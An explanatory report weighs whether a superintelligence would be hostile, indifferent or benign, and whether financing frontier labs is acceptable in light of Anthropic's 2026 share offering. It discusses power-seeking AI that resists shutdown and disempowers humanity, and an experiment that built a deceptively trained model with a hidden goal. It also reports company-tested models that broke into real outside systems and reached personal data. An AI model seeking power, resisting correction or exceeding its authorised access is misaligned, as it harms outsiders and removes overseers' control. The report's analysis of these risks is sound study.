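# Would a superintelligence be hostile or benign, and is it acceptable to finance the labs building it?

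## What does the question ask, and why does it reach investors?

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) describes as a system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. Nobody has built a superintelligence. The companies in the best position to do so are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who work on the subject disagree about whether a superintelligence would treat humans well. Because frontier labs need a great deal of money, investors who see a serious chance of catastrophe face the practical question of whether it is acceptable to fund these labs or own part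 of them.

### The Anthropic share offering

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put that choice before the general public in November 2026, when it first sold shares on the stock market, at $83 each. According to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026), the company sold more than 956 million shares and raised about $79.4 billion, while existing holders sold over 23 million of theirs, for a total above $81.3 billion. By NPR's count, no company had ever raised as much in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, so demand was higher than it had expected.

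Not all of that money went to the lab. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes that the company received nothing from the shares existing holders sold, which at $83 each came to just under $2 billion. But Anthropic also raised $26 billion by selling shares to selected investors in a private placement alongside the public sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic files for potentially biggest IPO ever despite CEO's AI risk warning* (2026) reports that the company told prospective investors it might spend some of the proceeds on acquiring other businesses and on infrastructure to compete with rivals.

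US law requires a company that sells shares to the public to tell buyers what could go wrong. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of such risk factors in the 335-page prospectus that Anthropic filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. SpaceX, which listed in June, had 38. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff or running short of computing power, but one sentence reports a concern that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to the filing, the danger arises if companies develop and operate such systems without appropriate safeguards and oversight, and particularly if people misuse, copy or weaponise them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Some of the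 people who hold this concern work at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the company as saying that it exists "within our organization".

A risk factor is poor evidence of how likely something is. Shareholders can sue over a danger that the company knew about and left out, so lawyers have good reason to list even remote ones. Nor is the sentence a forecast that Anthropic's own models will end humanity. But its conditions are less reassuring than they seem, because elsewhere in the filing the company declines to promise that it will meet them. NPR noted that the company gives no assurance that its safeguards will prove adequate. Nolan pointed to a warning that the company may become less able to measure how well its models' aims match the intended ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*,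 also found an admission that the models' capabilities may advance faster than the company can develop and test the corresponding safety measures.

### Hostile, indifferent or benign

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Disempowerment, which overlaps with existential risk, is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive. Senator Bernie Sanders described something close to disempowerment in a late 2025 op-ed, *Who Should be in Charge of the Transformation into an AI World?*, where he wrote of a "very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet (Sanders, 2025). People might live on in comfort but have no way of changing how things go, and philosophers disagree about how bad that would be.

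AI researchers most often use the word "misalignment" for what might cause such an outcome. It means that a system has goals or dispositions that differ from those its developers intended. Misuse is different, because a model that helps a terrorist with a pathogen may be doing exactly what its user asked. The prospectus sentence covers both dangers, and an investor has reason to take both into account, but whether a superintelligence would be hostile or benign is a question about the system's own goals.

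A hostile superintelligence would have harming people as a goal. For example, a system that a government trained to destroy an enemy population might still treat human deaths as worth pursuing after the war ended. An indifferent superintelligence would give people's welfare no weight. If its only goal were to find ever larger prime numbers, it might cover farmland with power stations to run its computers and cause a famine as a side effect. A benign superintelligence would give people's welfare enough weight that they fare well. It could still search for primes, as long as it gave people enough weight to stop building wherever more construction would deprive them of food.

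Most of those who warn of catastrophe have in mind a machine that is indifferent to people, like the prime-hunter, rather than a hostile one like the war machine. Hatred of people is a rather specific thing for a goal to contain. Somebody would have to put it there, or some accident of training would have to produce it, even though the labs train hard in the opposite direction. Indifference requires only that training fail to instill concern for people, since countless possible goals make no mention of them. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* recounts that in 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, planned a deliberately deceptive version of Claude to test whether ordinary training could cure it. The secret goal he chose was to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The word is a standing joke in the field and alludes to an old thought experiment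 about a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, without bearing them any ill will.

Something similar has already happened on a far smaller scale. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. In one case, Mills reports, a model found a password, gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is the company's account of its own products, and none of the models was a superintelligence. But if the account is right, the models broke into outsiders' systems without any hostility toward them.

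The fear of disaster depends on more than indifference, since a stone is indifferent to people and harms nobody. It also assumes that the system is very capable and that its goals give it a use for things people need. Both assumptions require argument.

### Reactions to the sale

The day after Anthropic's prospectus became public, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. She argued that so large an influx of capital would speed up the technology during a public debate about its dangers, which "demand greater scrutiny before they become intertwined with the public capital markets", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns*. She also raised a risk to savers. Index funds buy whatever shares a market index contains, and the firms that compile the big indexes had this year dropped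 the waiting periods for newly listed companies. Warren warned that funds holding Americans' retirement savings would therefore have to buy Anthropic even if the shares were volatile or overpriced. Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026) reports this warning, her ten questions to the company and her deadline of 3 November.

On the eve of trading, she said that Anthropic had failed to answer for the threat to retirements and the financial system, and called on the SEC and Congress to act. In the same report, Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*, Evan LeFlore of the campaign group Better Markets said that anyone with a broad index fund would probably own part of the company within weeks, without deciding to buy a share. This makes the moral question awkward, because many people now finance or own a frontier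 lab through their pensions.

Sanders objected more to building the technology than to selling the shares. In a letter of 10 August to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Sanders (2026) wrote that their companies were losing control of what they were developing. He urged them to pause advanced AI development and warned that Congress could intervene if they did not, according to TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development* (2026). Three days before Anthropic's shares began trading, he repeated the demand for a pause in a post welcoming a Californian lawsuit against OpenAI. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reproduces the post.

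On 19 November, the first day of trading in Anthropic's shares, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters in San Francisco. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful AI systems without human involvement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the protesters included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety. At noon, members of a second group, Stop AI, sat down in front of the entrance, and police arrested four of them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Katja Grace told KTVU that "we can't tell what the AIs want" and that giving them more power was therefore very dangerous. Her objection is that we don't know the systems' goals, so it would hold even if those goals turned out to be harmless.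 Demonstrators outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York were also worried about pensions. One organiser told Common Dreams, in *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’*, that teachers and firefighters will pay for the loss if AI shares collapse.

Anthropic replied that it takes the danger seriously and that this is a reason to trust it. NPR reported that at the opening bell, Amodei promised that the company would not rush to train or release its models and would wait until it was confident that they were safe and that people could keep control of them. He said a stronger financial position only strengthened the company's resolve. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had sought a "race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. The firm is also a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines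 to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's purpose as the development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, was less sure how much this would matter. He told NPR that if the company makes safety decisions that hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to put pressure on it. Whether or not Amodei's promise is sincere, it has not yet been tested by unhappy public shareholders.

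### Who has paid for the labs so far

The public was late to invest in the labs. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit, with pledges from its founders and wealthy people they knew, including Elon Musk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Professional investors followed with much larger sums. The investment firm ICONIQ led a $13 billion round for Anthropic in September 2025 with Fidelity and Lightspeed, according to Reuters' *Anthropic valued at $183 billion after $13 billion fundraise led by ICONIQ* (2025). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic gets $13Bn in latest round, valuation triples to $183Bn* (2025) also lists the sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Singapore and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, so some schoolteachers had a small indirect stake in Anthropic more than a year before the offering.

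Large technology companies have also backed Anthropic, above all Amazon and Google, which sell it computing power. Anthropic had raised a total of $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Business Today. Before it listed in November, ordinary savers could already own part of a frontier lab through Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind and whose shares have traded for two decades. The listing let them buy shares in a company whose main business is training frontier models and which itself warns of existential risk.

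### From the danger to the money

Whether it is acceptable to finance the labs depends on four questions. How likely is a catastrophe if the labs carry on? How much risk of catastrophe may some people impose on others? What does an investor's money change, if anything? Is taking part wrong in itself, even if the investor's money makes no difference? The answers to the first two determine whether a lab does wrong by building a superintelligence. If it does, the answers to the last two determine whether its investors do wrong as well.

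Imposed risk needs its own step because most of the people in danger are not the ones buying shares. A shareholder has accepted that they might lose the purchase price and stands to gain if things go well, but someone with no shares and no pension hasn't agreed to any risk. In ordinary business, the promise of compensation helps make risks to third parties tolerable. That promise may be missing here. Anthropic warned, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

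A firm answer at one step can make another step matter less. Anyone certain that a superintelligence would be benign, and that nobody could misuse it, need not worry about financing a catastrophe. Someone who thinks no private company may take even a 1% chance of killing everybody can stop arguing about the exact figure, because Amodei's own estimate, which Nolan reports as 10% to 25%, is far above that limit. If a purchase changes nothing at the lab, the size of the danger has no bearing on the purchase's consequences, and the case against buying depends entirely on whether it is wrong to take part. Someone who believes that profiting from a wrong is itself wrong doesn't have to trace where the money goes, but must still show that the lab is doing wrong.

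Even a confident estimate of the probability of catastrophe does not settle whether to invest, because the decision also depends on what the money does. If investment strengthens a careful lab against careless rivals, as Anthropic's defenders maintain, a higher probability gives more reason to invest. If shareholders instead push the lab towards haste, as Tallarita worries, a higher probability gives more reason to stay out.

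Two of Anthropic's critics seem to agree about the danger of AI but disagree about whether buying shares in the company affects it. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, urged prospective buyers to think twice before risking the lives of their loved ones, according to UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic's IPO*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* quotes Coxon as saying outside the company's headquarters, "It literally doesn't matter whether they invest." He said the priority was to stop recursive self-improvement, by law if necessary. This comparison takes Coxon's remark at face value, though he was commenting to reporters and not giving a worked-out argument.

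## Would high intelligence bring good values with it?

The risk of catastrophe depends partly on what a superintelligence would want, and many people expect such a clever machine to want good things. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe this as an unspoken assumption about AI. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, rejects the idea but explains that it appeals because smarter people tend to reason better and know more, which should also apply to morality. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. If intelligence does bring good values, making AI systems more capable also makes their goals safer, and investors mainly have to worry about misuse.

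### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the opposing view the orthogonality thesis. He wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

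A paperclip maximiser is a machine in an old thought experiment whose only final goal is to make paperclips. If its designers kept increasing its intelligence, it would find cheaper alloys, design better factories and predict more accurately how people would react to its plans. It would also learn that people use paperclips to hold paper together and that nobody needs a trillion of them. None of this would give it a reason to stop, because its goal is to make paperclips whether or not people have a use for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Orthogonality Thesis* that the machine's reasoning would be ordinary. If an alien credibly offered people a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip they made, they would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make lots of them. The machine could do the same planning without the payment.

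This picture fits a view of reason that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. People use reason to work out how to get what they want, but reason does not determine what they want. A traveller who learns that a bridge has collapsed takes another road only because she already wants to reach the other side. Similarly, learning that people suffer would change a machine's plans only if it already cared about suffering or needed healthy people for something else.

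Bostrom draws support from Hume, but his argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might never acquire those beliefs. Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and skill at planning is what would make a machine powerful.

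*General purpose intelligence*, by Stuart Armstrong, concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, a highly intelligent machine that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. This exception does not cover goals like making paperclips.

### Possible, equally easy or likely

People use the orthogonality thesis to support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a superintelligence with almost any goal is possible. Bostrom's definition covers only this claim, and he adds in a footnote that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal. This weakest claim is hard to deny, since there is no obvious contradiction in a brilliant planner wanting only paperclips.

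A bolder claim is that such minds are as easy to build as any others. Yudkowsky's "strong form" of the thesis comes close to this. He holds that an intelligent agent can pursue any goal with no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. But this concerns the agent's own thinking, and engineers might still find some goals harder to instil than others. Bostrom himself expected that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. If so, the goals that are easier to instil are worse for people. However, he wrote this in 2012, before companies trained large models on human writing, and that training may have changed which goals are easy to instil.

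Aaronson rejects the claim that matters most to an investor, that actual training is likely to produce a superintelligence with strange or harmful goals. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* quotes him as accepting that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips but calling this "a nontrivial achievement". He argues that intelligence and goals are normally this separate only when somebody has made an effort to separate them. He also regards knowledge as a means of moral improvement, and thinks that anyone who agrees must reject the claim about actual training.

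Aaronson's evidence comes from humans, who may be a poor guide to machines. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical, and both belong to a tiny cluster within the range of possible minds. People who become kinder through education start with a human brain and usually with some concern for others. A machine that lacked this concern might learn just as much without becoming kinder. Aaronson's argument is more persuasive if training on human writing gives a machine something like that concern.

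### Would it discover what is right and act on it?

Some philosophers think that a superintelligence would become good whatever goals its makers gave it. They argue that there are moral truths, which hold regardless of what anyone wants, that a superintelligence would discover them, and that discovering them would move it to act on them. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it. The argument needs all three premises, so doubt about each one lowers the probability of the whole. Someone who gave the first a 70% chance, and each of the others 70% if those before it were true, would give all three together about a 34% chance.

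Even if moral truths exist, they might not favour people. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. If that view were true, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement for this, so a perfectly moral machine would kill everyone. Müller and Cannon (2021), who criticise the usual argument for AI risk in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also think there is something to be said for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate it. The argument for a benign superintelligence must therefore also assume that what is right is good for people.

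If there are moral truths, a superintelligence would plausibly discover them, since it should surpass people at moral reasoning as well as other cognitive tasks. Bostrom suggests that a system could be excellent at planning but lack some faculty it needs to grasp moral facts fully. This is easy to imagine in a specialised planner but harder in a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything. Such a machine could at least predict what the best moral philosophers would conclude.

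But a machine could know what is right without caring about it. Häggström imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. It correctly works out that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments, but kills them anyway because it cares only about Go. Even if the Commandments were the true morality, knowing this would stop the machine only if the knowledge also motivated it. People often act against what they believe is right. Häggström mentions a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin, and such a man may know that he is doing wrong.

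Immanuel Kant is Hume's best-known opponent on this point. As Müller and Cannon summarise him, greater rationality brings better insight into morality and a stronger motive to act on it. But Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, and a machine could plan superbly without it. Other philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling at least some reluctance to do it. If they are right, the Go machine does not truly judge that killing is wrong. But it would still know everything it needed to predict and outwit people, and greater intelligence would not obviously lead it to make moral judgements that carry this reluctance. Even if it did make them, its reluctance might be weak, like that of an addict who feels guilty and steals anyway. Dung also argues that people who think a superintelligence must be moral misunderstand what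 this link between judgement and motivation implies.

### Would it rethink its goals?

Müller and Cannon's argument relies less on moral theory. They point out that the usual case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. People with general intelligence can ask whether a goal is worth having. For example, an adult playing chess with a child may decide that their enjoyment of the game matters more than winning, and let the child win. In disaster scenarios, a chess machine also considers more than the game, since it realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why such a machine would not also see the point of reflecting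 on its goals.

Häggström replies that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal but would rarely have a reason to change it, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, and that would nearly always be its current one. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful machine that can read the maximiser's code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser obeys, the other machine will build and maintain a heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips. If it refuses, the other machine will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds. The maximiser gives up its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

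His reply is convincing for a machine with one precise and stable final goal. But he admits that assuming such goals are possible is somewhat circular, because that is part of what his opponents question. A machine with many vague and conflicting goals, like most people's, might well revise some of them. It would still have to judge the revisions by things it already cared about, so if it began with no concern for people, reflection might not produce any. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that a machine's goals might settle at one of several stable points, depending on where they started. In that case, reflection could improve a machine's values, but its makers would still have to give it a good starting point.

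### Do intelligence and values develop together?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the idea that a powerful intelligence could be given any arbitrary goal. He argues that intelligence needs values because the world offers too many possibilities to examine. Even a chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could unfold in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, which he notes is more than the number of particles in the universe. An intelligent agent must therefore use its values to pick out what is relevant. In animals, knowledge and values evolved together because both helped them survive. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude, absorb both from human writing. Heylighen concludes that if someone asked such a model for a plan to maximise paperclip production, it would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its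 training would make that a plausible step.

Heylighen may be right that intelligence needs some values, but they need not be kind ones. Chess programs beat the best human players while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games. They have learned which positions are promising, but only for winning. Similarly, an owl has to pick out the rustle of a mouse from other sounds at night, but it does this to catch and eat the mouse.

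Heylighen also writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he explains wars and coups by an evolved drive for dominance. So the process that made humans intelligent also made some of them tyrants. He expects AI to be different because companies select it for usefulness, which tends to make it submissive. That may be true, but then good values would come from how companies select and train their systems, and different training could produce different values. Human writing is not a reliable source of kindness either. People condemn fraud and massacre in their writing, but they also describe how these are carried out and sometimes praise them.

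### Would curiosity protect people?

Elon Musk proposed making AI curious when he launched his company xAI in 2023. He argued that an AI that wanted above all to understand the universe would be good for humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. This doesn't conflict with the orthogonality thesis, since curiosity would be a final goal that developers still had to train the AI to have.

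His prediction has some merit, because a curious machine that destroyed humanity would lose the chance to study it and could not easily undo the mistake. But people often harm the things that interest them. Biologists have studied fruit flies for more than a century, breeding them with deformities and dissecting them in huge numbers. A machine with a similar interest in human beings might starve a city to see how its people behaved. It might also decide that it needed only a few thousand people, or only detailed records of them. If it learned to predict people well, it might become more interested in an experiment that required their farmland.

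A love of truth would not prevent this. A truth-seeking machine would learn that starvation is painful, but that would give it a reason to feed people only if it cared about them.

### What the thesis establishes

Some people wrongly treat the orthogonality thesis as evidence that disaster is almost certain. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* sets out their reasoning: the range of possible goals is enormous and only a tiny part of it is compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence would almost certainly have a goal outside that part. This would follow if training picked a goal at random, but nearly all developers want a system that is good for people. The essay argues that this could matter a great deal if such a system is about as easy to build as any other. Developers may fail, but the size of the range of possible goals doesn't show how likely that is.

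The thesis therefore allows for a superintelligence that cares deeply about people as well as one that cares only about paperclips. A lab cannot assume that a more intelligent model will have better goals. Its critics cannot conclude that a dangerous superintelligence is highly likely just because one is possible. They also need to show that training is likely to produce unintended goals, and that a system with such goals would have reason to act against people.

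## Would a system with other goals come into conflict with people?

A superintelligence with goals that nobody intended might be harmless, but those who fear a catastrophe argue that almost any goal could bring it into conflict with people. Even a system that only wanted to compose fugues would do better with more computers and electricity, and with nobody able to switch it off. People now control the computers, the electricity and the switch, so the system would have a reason to take that control from them. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

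### The argument from power-seeking

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put forward an early version of this idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in the 2012 paper that named the orthogonality thesis. Both thought that some of an intelligent agent's behaviour could be predicted without knowing its final goal. They expected it to try to survive, keep its goals unchanged, improve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom argued that because these things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Much of the later dispute is about whether that conclusion follows.

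Later authors gathered these means under the heading of power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a six-step argument about the period up to 2070. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. The argument runs as follows:

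1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with a large impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
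5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about 5% for the whole argument. He raised this to more than 10% in May 2022. He thought at least one premise was probably false, but he was still disturbed by the chance that all of them were true.

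He also explains why losing control of such a system would be unlike an ordinary accident. Nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it, and might plan better than they do.

The argument depends on four claims that people often treat as one: power would be useful to the system, the system will seek it, it will seek it at humanity's expense, and it will succeed. Each claim can be true while the next is false. A million dollars would be useful to most nurses, but few organise their lives around getting it. Hardly any would rob a bank for it, and some of those who tried would be caught.

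### Why power would be useful

The prime-hunting machine from earlier in this report shows why so many goals call for the same means. With more computers it can test more numbers, and it needs electricity to run them. If somebody switches it off, it finds no more primes. If its operators give it a new goal, such as predicting the weather, it will probably stop looking. The machine therefore has reasons to keep running and to acquire computers, even if it doesn't fear death or enjoy being in charge. A machine with the goal of curing cancer would have the same reasons.

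Tarsney (2025) makes this more precise in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* by treating power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about and how probable it can make them. A destroyed agent can only do nothing, which a surviving agent can usually do too, so survival adds options without taking any away. Free information works similarly, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power improve an agent's chances at whatever it decides to do. Tarsney admits that this picture is idealised, since staying alive and learning things both take resources in practice.

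Some goals are exceptions. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to build better technology or hoard resources would delay the delivery.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals from change. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that it need not. An agent is irrational about means if it has a goal and fails to take the steps the goal requires. Suppose the prime-hunter loses interest in primes at noon. It hunts for them until noon and no longer has the goal afterward, so it never neglects a goal it has. Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon applies here too, because the machine would judge the change by its current goal, which covers the primes it could find in the afternoon. In an online discussion of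 the paper, one reader argued that developers will probably build systems whose present preferences extend to the future, because people's preferences roughly do too.

### Stop or continue

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to give the idea a mathematical basis. In a small example of how their result works, an agent can either stop or continue. Stopping leads to one final state, where the agent stays for good. Continuing lets it choose any one of three other final states. Each final state has a reward, a number that measures how much the agent values ending up there, and nothing else matters to the agent.

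Suppose a random process sets the four rewards independently, using the same distribution for each and producing no ties. The highest reward is then equally likely to fall on any of the four states. The agent reaches one of these states by stopping and the other three by continuing, so continuing is best with probability 3/4. If continuing gives access to n states, the probability is n/(n+1), which is about 91% for ten states and 99% for ninety-nine. Continuing is usually best because it gives access to more states, even if the agent doesn't value continuing for its own sake.

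The same proportion appears without any random process. Four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 different orders. The 10 falls on stopping in 6 of these and on another state in the other 18. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements like these when they write that "most" reward functions favour an action.

They define an agent's power in a given state as how well it could do from there on average, across many possible goals:

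POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward that the best plan starting from state s would collect, and R(s) is the reward of s itself. R(s) is subtracted because the agent can no longer influence where it already is. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If every reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent with one final state open to it has a power of 1/2. With two final states it has 2/3, and with three it has 3/4. This 3/4 is the average value of the best available state, not the probability that continuing is best.

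Their theorems cover much larger environments. One applies when two actions lead to separate regions and the first region contains a copy of the second with the states renamed. In that case, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Models of this kind often represent a switched-off machine as a single state with no way out. A larger region can easily contain a copy of such a state, so for most reward functions it is best to avoid being switched off.

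Whether an agent does best by taking the more powerful position depends on the conditions, even when its rewards are random. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains an environment in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is best only a third of the time.

### Why counting goals may mislead

Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies, meaning plans that collect the most reward possible. They left for later work the task of extending the theory to the imperfect policies that real systems learn. They also count every arrangement of the rewards equally, as if training picked goals at random. If training instead gives stopping the highest reward in 99 systems out of 100, continuing is best for only 1% of systems, even though 18 of the 24 arrangements favour it. Adding a thousand more final states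 would not change that 1%.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection using himself as an example. He could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If someone shuffled the four numbers at random, he would prefer one of the crimes three times out of four. But he doesn't think he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his values were not assigned at random. He thinks that a superintelligence with a reasonable ability to learn morality, trained on reasonable though imperfect data, would be no more likely to have shuffled values than he is.

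Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how a model divides up the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that is a good prediction, developers have an easy way to make machines harmless. But a sensible agent would probably value all the sheep-counting states about equally, because they are much alike. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will choose, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

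The best defence of the theorem is that training may settle only part of a system's goals. Developers can reward a model for stopping in the situations they test, but some of its preferences about new situations may be close to arbitrary, and counting could be a fair guide to those. The theorem has no bearing on how much training leaves open, which is an empirical question. In the online discussion *Instrumental Convergence?*, a reader of Gallow's draft similarly argued that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to goals is to ask how often actual training produces them.

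### Would the system seek enough power to be dangerous?

Thorstad's main complaint is that the arguments support a weaker claim than the one they rely on. Power may help with many goals, so many agents may pursue some of it, but the argument for catastrophe requires them to pursue enough that they would disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad says he would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

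People usually fill the gap by saying that the systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To threaten humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that harm.

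Thorstad discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours in order to test treatments. Thorstad thinks this is plausible only for a machine that follows crude instructions literally. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligence with this goal and say whether it would give everyone tumours. The model answered that it would not, and gave the right moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models understand what people mean by an instruction. It is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do with a real opportunity, since a system can give the right answer without having goals that match it.

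He also thinks that Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown supports the wrong step of the argument. A system's resistance to being switched off would help explain why people couldn't stop a takeover already under way, but it doesn't show that the system would attempt one. He may be dismissing the result too quickly, because resisting shutdown could itself start a conflict. If the prime-hunter's operators decide to turn it off, it can keep running only by taking away their ability to do so. If they call in the army, it must deal with the army too. A system with no prior goal of ruling could end up fighting for control over everyone able to stop it. Whether it would go that far depends on how much it values continuing and on what else it values, so Thorstad is still right to ask for further argument.

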